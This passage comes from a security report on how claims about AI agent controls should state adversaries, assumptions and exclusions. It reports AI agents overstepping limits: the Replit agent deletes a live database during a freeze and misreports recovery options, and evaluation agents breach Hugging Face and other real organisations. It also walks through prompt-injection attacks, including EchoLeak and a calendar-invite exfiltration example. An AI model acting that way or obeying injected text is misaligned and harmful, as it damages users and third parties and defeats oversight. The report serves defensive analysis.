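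The 0%, if accurate, is roughly what the design should produce. If a violation means an action the policy forbids, an engine that checks every action against the policy will permit none unless it has a bug or a call bypasses it. The test would be useful evidence that the engine works, but not that the policy forbids everything harmful. Under Microsoft's example policy, an agent could post the customer list to Slack without committing a violation.

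The comparison does support Microsoft's narrower conclusion that nobody should treat instructions to a model as a security boundary, because more than a quarter of a modest set of attacks apparently got past the instructions.

It is much weaker evidence about new attacks. Even if the 45 adversarial prompts were independent samples of the attacks an agent will meet, a clean result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6.4%, by the zero-failure calculation in the previous section. Spread evenly across ten risks, there would be only four or five prompts for each. Five clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, so 45 prompts can't justify a "full" in every row. There is also no indication that the attackers adapted their prompts after seeing the rules.

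The 15 valid prompts also matter, because an engine that denied every request would score 0% too. Neither Microsoft's post nor PolicyLayer's gives the number of valid requests the toolkit allowed. A company would need that number to judge whether its staff could work with the policy or would soon switch to permissive mode.

### Which version the documents describe

Microsoft's documents are hard to match to a particular release. A post by mosiddi on 9 April describes version 3.0.0, a public preview. PyPI's *Recent updates for agent_governance_toolkit* (2026) dates version 3.3.0 to 30 April. Rubinlake mentions versions 4.0.0 and 4.1.0 and reports that 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five.

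The limitations page must be older than version 4.0.0, because it mentions a change planned "for v4.0". The threat model has no date, and the March table is older than the launch post. Microsoft's *Changelog* contained only the notice "Documentation coming soon".

Microsoft may therefore have fixed some of the listed gaps, including the two identity prefixes that it planned to unify in 4.0. Rubinlake's review, which mentions 4.1.0, still warns about indirect injection and harmful sequences, but it bases the warning on the same limitations page, not on an independent test of the newer software. Rubinlake advises companies to assume that the red team's findings apply until they have checked the exact version they use.

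The coverage tables may be out of date too, so each table and limitation should list the release it was last checked against.

### Rewriting the ASI01 cell

An ASI01 entry that agrees with the limitations page might read:

> The toolkit partially covers goal hijacking. Its policy engine blocks any tool call that the loaded policy denies, even if an outsider's text has changed the agent's goal. This requires a deny-by-default policy and an application that sends every call through the engine. Text filters catch some familiar injection phrases, but their miss rate is unknown. The toolkit does not reliably detect the hijack, and it does not prevent harm through permitted calls, such as reading the customer list and then posting it to Slack. This entry was last checked against version [number].

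This version keeps the protection that Microsoft can reasonably claim, which is considerable for an agent with few permissions. Testers can also check it. They can tell a test agent to make a forbidden call and see whether the engine refuses, then tell it to post the customer list to Slack. If the list leaks, the company can remove that agent's Slack tool without waiting for better injection detection.

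## Three incidents compared with the protection that was assumed

A company can test its controls by telling a test agent to leak a customer list and seeing whether anything stops it. In the cases below, people instead learned what their controls didn't cover from outside researchers, a deleted database and break-ins at other organizations. The claims they had relied on have to be inferred from the controls in place and what the companies wrote afterwards.

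### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it disclose this material by sending an employee one email. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other documents, follow the email's instructions and write an answer that made the employee's browser send private data to the attacker.

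*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attacker as an outsider who has no account and can only send content to the company. Several controls stood between the attacker and the data.

| Control | Purpose | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Login and file permissions | Keep outsiders away from Copilot, and employees away from files they may not open | Someone who can't query Copilot can't direct it either |
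| Injection classifier | Block hostile text before the model reads it | Hostile emails look different from ordinary business requests |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | The filter recognises every valid way of writing a link |
| Content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images | Stop the browser from contacting an attacker's server | No site on the list will pass a request on to another server |
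| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | The model will cite a document even if the document tells it not to |

The file permissions worked, since Copilot read only what the employee could have opened. Microsoft had also considered hostile emails, or it wouldn't have deployed the classifier. The claim failed because all five assumptions in the table were false.

The link filter and the content security policy were deterministic controls, but a deterministic control repeats any error in its rules. The filter missed some valid ways of writing a link, and the policy, though correctly applied, allowed a site that could relay data outside.

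A series of controls also protects less well against an attacker who can work on them one at a time. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Ravia describes a first version of the attack that needed the employee to click a link, a later one that needed the employee to accept an invitation, and a final one that needed neither.

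Goldman reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Aim knew of no affected customers either, so the only known leaks are the researchers' own demonstrations.

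Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In his view, the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Microsoft has since fixed other flaws that could let Copilot disclose information, including one it recorded in *CVE-2026-42824*. *CVE-2026-42824* is brief and doesn't explain how an attack would begin.

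Customers may have had a way to protect themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Yet Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, mentions that organizations can configure Copilot not to use external emails. If that setting worked, an administrator needed a reason to turn it on, and a truthful statement would have supplied one:

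> Copilot reads only what the employee using it can open. Anyone who can email that employee can also get text to the model, which may follow it as instructions. A classifier blocks some of this text but not all. Filters remove external links in the forms we have tested, but if they miss one, anything Copilot has retrieved may leave the company without anyone clicking the link. If you can't accept this risk, you can exclude external email from Copilot.

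### The Replit deletion

Replit is a platform where people build software by instructing an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that this wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The deleted database belonged to the customer, although an OWASP slide describes it as Replit's own. Lemkin wrote that the agent "deleted our production database", in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) also describes it as the user's.

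Nobody had attacked the agent. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The freeze, which Fortune describes as a protective measure intended to prevent changes to production systems, was a message to the model. No software checked the agent's commands against it, and the agent could still delete the database.

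Lemkin's claim therefore had a clear property, that nothing would change, but no enforcement point. Asking to see each change first didn't add one, because that instruction also worked only if the agent followed it.

The agent then made recovery harder. It produced fake data and test results and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own earlier output is poor evidence of what caused that output. A user in Lemkin's position would do better to check the platform's logs and restore points directly.

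Replit's chief executive apologised, and Geeks Around Globe reports that the company introduced database separation and safer rollback. With separation, the agent builds and tests against a development copy instead of the live data. If the agent has no credentials for the live database, it can't delete those records, however it interprets its instructions. The user can still publish a harmful change from the development version, and separation doesn't protect other live services that the agent can reach.

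Before the change, Replit could truthfully have told customers:

> The agent can change or delete your live data. Telling it to stop does not block any command. You can enforce a freeze by removing its write access to the live database. If something goes wrong, it is safer to check the platform for a restore point than to rely on what the agent reports.

### The evaluation breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. In such tests, developers give a model a target to attack inside an environment they intend to seal off from the internet, and they switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do.

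OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its agents got around the controls isolating them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset-server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

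OpenAI had also intended to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR with help from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in supporting software. Like the coding assistant's container, the sandbox was secure only if the software behind it had no flaw that the adversary could exploit. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could find and exploit flaws, so OpenAI couldn't safely assume that they would fail to exploit one in that software.

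OpenAI also had evidence that the isolation had already failed. It reports that an internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, and that responders traced suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June. After a serious compromise of the supporting service in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't check OpenAI's report, so the history of the warnings depends on the company's own account.

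OpenAI's monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after learning from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a different one.

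A truthful statement about OpenAI's tests might have read:

> The sandbox blocks direct internet access, but it depends on shared services that may contain flaws we don't know about. We are testing these models' ability to find such flaws. If the models succeed, they may reach one another, our research systems and other organizations. Our reasoning monitors are off during these tests.

Anthropic's failure was simpler. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that it told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left access open. By Anthropic's account, no barrier enforced the isolation described in the prompt, although Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment.

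Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to one of three real organizations. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its post hadn't noticed the intrusions.

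Like Lemkin's freeze, "no internet access" existed only as text. But Anthropic's sentence was also false, and this probably made the harm more likely. The models took real companies for parts of a simulation, because the prompt had ruled out the alternative. A truthful statement to the people running the tests would have been:

> We tell the model that it has no internet access, but we have not checked that the network blocks that access. If a connection is open, the model may treat real systems as simulated and attack them. Nobody is watching the logs in real time.

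Anthropic considers its incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model act as its developers intend. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Anthropic's explanation accounts well for how its models reached the internet, but less well for what Claude Opus 4.7 did. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised that the target was real and continued the attack. A newer research model stopped once it reached that conclusion. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the difference, because the models had different tasks and the newer one was involved in only one run.

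### Harm without an outside attacker

In the Replit case and the evaluation breaches, nobody outside had planted instructions or tried to misuse the agent. For such cases, it is safer to list the agent itself as a possible source of harm in the adversary part of a claim, along with its tools and how skilfully it can use them. Otherwise that part may seem to have no entry, and a developer might conclude that there is nothing to defend against.

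This doesn't require a view about the agent's intentions. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, after many of them had received impossible tasks. The effects on the organizations whose systems the agents entered were much like those of a deliberate attack.

Listing the agent as a threat source changes which controls are relevant. A classifier that scans incoming text for injections would have found nothing to block in Lemkin's project, because there was no hostile text. CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from its planner, but this doesn't help if the planner misinterprets a legitimate request. Denying the agent permission to delete data works against both attacks and mistakes, because the database rejects the command whatever caused it.

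Whether a control is enough also depends on the agent's skill. Separate database credentials are probably enough for a coding agent that misreads an instruction, but may not be for a model that can find unknown flaws in the software that checks those credentials. OpenAI now advises that no single control "should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and recommends several independent ones. EchoLeak shows why a claim of independence needs evidence, since Microsoft had several controls and one email got past them all.

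### Which OWASP entries fit

| Incident | Closest agentic entries | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The route by which the data left, and the assumptions behind each filter |
| Replit | ASI10 Rogue Agents; ASI02 Tool Misuse; ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, for the false claim about rollback | The freeze had no enforcing point, and the agent had access to live data |
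| OpenAI's evaluations | ASI10; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | The agents weren't supposed to communicate at all, and earlier warnings hadn't stopped the tests |
| Anthropic's evaluations | ASI02; ASI10, loosely | The network was open, and the prompt told the model otherwise |

Analysts disagree about how to classify EchoLeak on OWASP's list for language-model applications. Ravia assigns it to three entries and prefers prompt injection, while Reddy and Gujral spread its steps over five. Entry numbers can also change between editions. LLM06 is sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 edition, which Reddy and Gujral use, but excessive agency in the 2025 edition.

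ASI10, OWASP's category for rogue agents, fits the other incidents less well than its name suggests. OWASP's rogue agent pursues goals nobody gave it, whereas Anthropic's models pursued the goal in their instructions. The Replit agent may just have run the wrong command. Following ASI07 could even lead to the wrong fix for OpenAI, because checking who sent each message helps agents that need to work together, and OpenAI needed to remove the channel.

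The supply-chain entry, ASI04, describes an agent loading something an attacker has altered. In Anthropic's case, the agent produced the malicious package and other people's computers installed it. A coverage table that lists only threats to the agent's owner would leave out the threat to those people.

A developer might mark ASI10 as covered because staff can shut an agent down. OpenAI's staff could do that too, but OpenAI reports that when responders traced the activity to an evaluation on 27 June, the on-call team advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

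## What agent developers disclose, and the dispute over publishing limits

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Replit could each have described the limits of their controls before anything went wrong, because they knew how those controls worked or could have found out. Few agent developers publish such descriptions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count, based on a survey of what developers had made public about each of 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025.

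### How the Index counts

Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls, make changes outside the conversation and handle loosely worded requests. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming, and either the product or its developer had to be prominent. The selection includes 12 chat agents (such as Claude Code), five browser agents (such as Perplexity's Comet) and 13 enterprise platforms (such as Microsoft Copilot Studio).

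Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites and demonstrations, and a second person checked every entry. The researchers didn't test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card (safety report) for the agent itself | 4 |
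| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation described | 9 |
| No guardrails described | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found nothing public for 135 of these (56%). Of the other 1,110 entries, only 92 (8%) were blank. Enterprise platforms had 66% of their safety entries blank, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one field each.

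The contrast is smaller for test results. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents and internal safety results for about five, so most developers published neither.

The count of four system cards is also uncertain. It includes ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but elsewhere in the same paper Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product. Claude Code's entry cites the card for its underlying model, Opus 4.5, which has a section on misuse of agents. Whether that counts as a system card for Claude Code depends on how much information about a product its model's card must include. This matters because a model can behave very differently in different products, as the results for Opus 4.6 in a coding environment and a graphical interface showed.

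Developers of more autonomous agents don't seem to disclose much more about them. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers had published a safety evaluation of how the agent behaves as an agent for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. Perplexity's Comet is one of the most autonomous agents in the Index, and users can't easily intervene while it works on a task. Perplexity has published research on defending browsers against prompt injection, but the Index's researchers found no safety results for Comet itself, no third-party tests and no description of a sandbox.

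### What a blank entry shows

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. "None found" under sandboxing means a buyer can't check for a sandbox from public documents, though the product may still have one. HubSpot, for example, had outside testers try to break into its Breeze agents, but it didn't publish the method or the results.

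*Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the University of Cambridge's press summary of the research, goes further than the Index by describing developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. Some developers may be doing that, but others may have no evidence, and a survey of public documents can't distinguish between the two. A buyer can find out which is the case by asking the developer directly.

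A filled entry doesn't show that a control works, either. The entries average 14 words, and the researchers took them from what developers had published. Claude Code, the best-documented agent in the Index, was one of eight with known incidents or reported security concerns. Researchers probably look harder at popular products, so an agent may have no reported problems only because nobody has looked for them.

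The Index also has no fields for the adversary, assumptions or exclusions. A developer can fill the sandboxing field by saying that the agent runs in a virtual machine, without mentioning that the machine has an open internet connection. Counting filled fields therefore probably overstates how much developers disclose about limits.

These counts are as of 31 December 2025, and some developers have published more since then. Anthropic, for example, has published newer tests of Claude in Chrome. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, reported the same imbalance, with ample information about capabilities and little about safety. The two editions can't be used to show a trend, because the second uses different rules for choosing agents and keeps only nine of the earlier fields unchanged.

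### The case for publishing limits

The most practical reason to publish limits is that deployers can add a control if they know it's missing. For example, a company that reads Microsoft's list of its toolkit's limitations can remove the Slack tool from an agent that handles customer data.

Publishing a control's limits matters more for agents than for most software because several companies usually build one agent together. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and a customer chooses the triggers and permissions. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use the platform, and customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot requires approval of actions by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents work without it. Unless each company documents what its controls leave open, the others have to guess. OpenAI,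 for example, states that the harness, the software that runs an agent's loop, does not by itself provide a sandbox, which a deployer could easily get wrong.

Published limits also help with vulnerability reports. Eighteen of the 30 agents already have a programme for receiving them. If the developer has said which findings it will fix, as Microsoft does for Windows and OpenClaw's maintainers do for their gateway, a researcher can work out what to demonstrate before starting the work.

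The third argument comes from economics. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that security products have the same problem George Akerlof described in the used car market. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers won't pay full price for any car, and owners of good cars stop selling.

Invented prices for two email agents show how it works. A careful company spends $30 a month per user and a careless one spends $10. Buyers who could tell them apart would pay $40 for the careful company's agent and $15 for the other. If they can't tell, and believe that half the agents on sale are careful, they will pay at most

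0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $15 = $27.50.

The careful company loses $2.50 per user at that price, so it either leaves the market or stops spending on security. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $15. The careful company could stay only if buyers believed that at least 60% of agents were careful.

Disclosure helps a careful company only if careless competitors can't copy it. Anyone can print "protects against prompt injection" without risk. A claim that no command can read files outside one folder is riskier to copy, because a customer can test it in an afternoon. Stating exclusions also helps, because testers then know which results would count against the claim.

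The first company to list its weaknesses may look worse than rivals that list none, and the rivals' salespeople can quote the list. If buyers treated silence as a bad sign, companies with decent controls would have a reason to disclose their limits, but 135 blank entries suggest that buyers aren't yet doing this or have little influence. OpenAI suggests that companies ask outside vendors for their threat models and past security audits before connecting an agent to their services. A buyer who sends every vendor the same request removes most of the advantage of staying silent.

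### Whether limits help attackers

The obvious objection to publishing what a product doesn't stop is that attackers can use the list to decide where to aim. Staufer and colleagues considered this risk for the Index itself, since the gaps it reports could lead malicious people to weak products. They judged that the benefits outweighed the risk, partly because they used only public information and did no vulnerability research of their own, but they didn't measure either the benefits or the risk.

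The traditional answer is Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key quickly but can't easily replace its equipment. The same reasoning applies to the coding assistant's container, because an attacker who knows that commands run in a container still has to get out of it.

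The principle has limits. It describes how engineers should build a system, and an agent whose builders ignored it may well be safer if its details stay secret for a while. It also fits probabilistic controls poorly. An injection filter usually has no key to change after a leak, so an attacker who knows which phrases it catches can avoid them. The principle also gives no reason to publish an unfixed flaw in a particular product. Aim Security, for example, disclosed EchoLeak only after Microsoft had fixed it.

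Most useful statements of limits stay well within these bounds. An operator who reads "The filter misses some injections, and an injected agent can forward anything in the inbox" knows to restrict forwarding. The maker doesn't need to include a phrase that gets past the filter. A determined attacker can find the same limit by buying the product and experimenting, as Aim's team did with Copilot, but an operator is much less likely to do so.

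Publishing a control's limits may still save an attacker some of the work of finding them, and it doesn't help operators who never read the statement. The case for publishing is therefore stronger when the statement reaches operators along with steps they can take to address those limits.

### Responsibility and readers

A second objection is that a disclaimer moves responsibility onto people who often have no power to act on it. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents mostly offer optional guardrails and disclose little about built-in ones, which leaves much of the work to the customer. OpenAI's guide states that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if customers accept this.

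Publishing a limit and accepting responsibility for it are separate decisions. A developer can state that its link filter may miss some links and still promise to fix the filter when someone finds a missed link, which is roughly how Microsoft treats the named boundaries in Windows. OpenAI divides responsibility more fairly elsewhere in the same guide. When a provider runs the platform, OpenAI expects the provider to isolate customers from one another and protect any login keys it stores. The customer decides who may use the agent and which data it may reach. A limits page could likewise name the responsible party beside each exclusion.

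This reply doesn't help everyone. An employee whose company has chosen an agent may have no access to its settings. Someone who sends a confidential email to a person with an inbox agent may not know the agent exists, since 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for telling people they were dealing with an AI. A limits page can't protect these people, so the company that deploys the agent has to protect them.

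A third objection is that hardly anyone reads such pages. Many people exposed their OpenClaw gateways to the internet even though the project's policy puts this out of scope. A better-written page would probably not have helped most of them, whereas a safer default works even for people who don't read the policy.

Still, a limits page can be useful even if few people read it. One security engineer can read it for a company with 10,000 employees, and a reviewer can pass its contents to many customers, as the consultancy Rubinlake did with Microsoft's list. Anderson's argument also requires only enough informed buyers to make security worth paying for. The Index doesn't show how many deployers change their settings after reading about a limit, because it records only what developers publish.

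The last objection, and the most awkward for a conscientious developer, is that a longer list of exclusions looks more complete. A reader who sees 20 known gaps may assume there are no others. Outsiders found some of the gaps on Microsoft's list for its toolkit, so there may well be more that are not listed.

Microsoft treats a Windows component as a security boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one. An agent developer can likewise state a narrow guarantee and treat everything else as excluded. The listed exclusions are then examples of what people are likely to get wrong, and leaving one out doesn't widen the guarantee.

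### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, as amended by the Digital Omnibus. Providers must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The table compares what these instructions must contain with the five parts of a claim.

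| Part | Closest requirement in Article 13 |
|---|---|
| Property | The accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect |
| Adversary | None stated |
| Enforcing point | None stated, except that the instructions must describe measures for human oversight |
| Assumptions | The intended purpose; known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected cybersecurity; necessary maintenance and software updates |
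| Exclusions | Limitations of performance; known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads and ranks job applications. An applicant could hide text in a CV telling the agent to rank it first. Article 13 doesn't mention prompt injection, but a provider that knows about this attack would struggle to argue that it isn't a known circumstance affecting the agent's cybersecurity. The provider would then have to mention the attack in the instructions for use, but wouldn't have to say whether it had tested the agent against applicants who try once or against people who keep refining their wording.

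Most of the agents in the Index would probably fall outside Article 13 in ordinary use. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields the high-risk rules cover. An assistant that sorts someone's private email doesn't obviously belong to any of these.

Article 13 also requires the provider to give the instructions to the deployer but doesn't require it to post them on a public website, so it mainly serves the first argument for publishing limits. A buyer comparing products might have to ask for the instructions, and an outside researcher might not see them at all.

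These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### What NIST has published

NIST, the American standards institute, has not finished its main guidance document on agents. In January 2026, its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asked the public about threats to agents and ways to reduce them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that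 established security practices still apply but need adapting. Commenters also asked the government for implementation guidance and standards, but the summary only records their opinions and sets no requirements.

The guidance they asked for may come from a series of control overlays, which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. The proposed cases include single-agent and multi-agent systems. In its January plan, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last of five and intended to finalise the series in 2027.

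NIST moved faster on incident response, publishing ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on 16 October 2026. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

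Two of the practices recommended in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* come close to a stated assumption and a statement of residual risk. The first is to design controls on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, an assumption OpenAI's sandbox in July would have needed. The second is to carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and to go ahead only when the organization's leadership is satisfied. The assessment appears to be for those leaders, so a customer might never see it.

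The practices also define a new category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The Replit agent's deletion of a database during a freeze would probably fit the definition. A leak through EchoLeak would not, although it would still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A developer could therefore truthfully report "no control incidents" in a year when attackers had used malicious emails to steal data from its customers' inboxes.

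## A complete security statement for an email agent

A security statement for a small agent can fit on a few pages. The example agent belongs to an invented accounting firm with three employees. It reads one accountant's inbox, sends replies and creates calendar events. All figures, versions, dates and test results for this agent are illustrative.

The agent has one tool for each job. The two email tools go through a mail gateway, a short program that the firm wrote. The gateway holds the mailbox login and fetches or sends messages when the agent calls those tools. The calendar tool goes through a calendar server, which is another company's software running on the firm's computer. The server holds the calendar login and passes each new event to the firm's online calendar service. About 60 emails arrive on a working day, 8 of them from people the accountant hasn't dealt with before.

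### Assets, sources of harm and boundaries

Version 1.0 of the statement, dated 1 September 2026, lists five assets:

1. The messages and attachments in the inbox, including clients' tax records and password-reset emails
2. The calendar, which should stay private and accurate
3. The authority to write to clients in the accountant's name
4. The logins for the mailbox and the calendar
5. The $40 a month that the firm has budgeted for model use

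It then describes four sources of harm. The first is an outside sender, who could be anyone who knows the accountant's address. The firm assumes that this person knows how the agent works, wants client records and can keep sending emails for months. The second is a malicious calendar server, which could come from its maker or from someone who has tampered with the maker's package. The third is the accountant, who may carelessly approve a message without reading it when busy. The fourth is an error the agent makes without an attacker's involvement, such as attaching one client's tax return to a reply to another client.

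The firm marks four trust boundaries:

- Between the inbox and the model's context, where strangers' text comes in.
- Between the agent and the mail gateway, where a proposed reply becomes a real one.
- Between the agent and the calendar server. Event details go out, and the server's tool descriptions and results come back into the context.
- Between the accountant and the agent, where approvals and changes to settings take effect.

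The model's provider and the calendar service also receive the firm's data. The firm has decided to trust them and records this as an assumption.

### What the tool protocol leaves to the firm

The agent and the calendar server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools. The MCP specification sets out principles of consent, privacy and tool safety. For example, the application that runs the agent must get the user's explicit consent before it exposes user data to a server or invokes any tool. But the specification also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It leaves implementers to build consent and authorization flows, document the security implications, add access controls and data protections, follow good security practice, and consider privacy when they design features.

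The consent rule is not a formal requirement, because the specification treats "must" as one only when it appears in capitals, and the rule uses lower case. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) does use capitals, but says only that there SHOULD always be a person who can deny a tool call. An application with a good reason to skip that step could still conform to the standard. The firm therefore can't conclude from "uses MCP" that anyone will see an event before the agent creates it.

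The strictest requirements also do little against a malicious server, because they apply to the server itself. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs, but a malicious server would ignore these rules. The maintainers only recommend the more useful measures, which apply to the client, the part of the agent's software that connects to the server. The client can show the user what a tool call contains before sending it, and check results before the model reads them.

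A server may also attach annotations to its tools, such as a read-only label. In March, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) warned that an untrusted server can apply this label to a tool that deletes files. The project told developers to use network controls or sandboxing if they need a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

The calendar server runs as a local process and exchanges messages with the agent over stdio, a program's standard input and output streams. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". A malicious server can run any code once someone has started it, so anyone who wants to run servers with reduced privileges has to provide the isolation. The exclusion is well written because it identifies the mistake a developer is likely to make and who has to supply the missing protection.

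### Four controls and their limits

| Control | Guarantee | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient allowlist, enforced by the mail gateway | The mail gateway sends no email to an address outside the firm's list of 140 without the accountant's approval, whatever the model requests. | The list does not control what the agent sends to those 140 addresses. |
| Injection detector, version 2.3 | The agent never reads an email that the detector flags, and the detector flagged 388 of 400 planted instructions in a test. | The detector missed 12 of the 400, and an attacker who keeps rewriting an email may get past it much more often. |
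| User approval for new recipients | Before the mail gateway sends an email to a new address, the accountant sees the address and the full text, and the approval covers that one message. | Approval does not help if the accountant clicks without reading. |
| Sandbox around the calendar server | The server cannot read the firm's files or connect to any host except the calendar service. | The sandbox does not limit what the server does with the calendar login or with the event details it receives. |

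The detector's guarantee rests on a deterministic rule that withholds flagged emails, but also on a detection result, 388 out of 400, that was measured for only one version against one set of attacks.

The firm also tested the accountant by having a colleague plant 20 harmful messages among the ordinary approval requests over a month. The accountant approved 7 of them. This result is uncomfortable to publish, but without it a reader would have to guess how much the approval step helps.

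None of the four controls protects the fifth asset, the model budget. An outside sender could flood the inbox and make the agent use up the month's $40 in a day. The statement therefore needs another exclusion: "These controls do not limit what the agent spends."

An exclusion must also suit the organization making it. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* leaves concerns about the underlying AI models out of its threat model. That is reasonable for a company whose customers connect its tool server to models they choose themselves. The accounting firm chose its agent's model, and the same exclusion would leave out the main way an outside sender can cause harm.

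### An invitation carries data out

Version 1.0 has a gap that an outside sender could exploit as follows:

1. A stranger sends an email asking for an appointment. Hidden text tells the agent to create an event, invite bookings@mallory.example, and copy the latest message from the tax office into the event's description.
2. The detector misses the hidden text.
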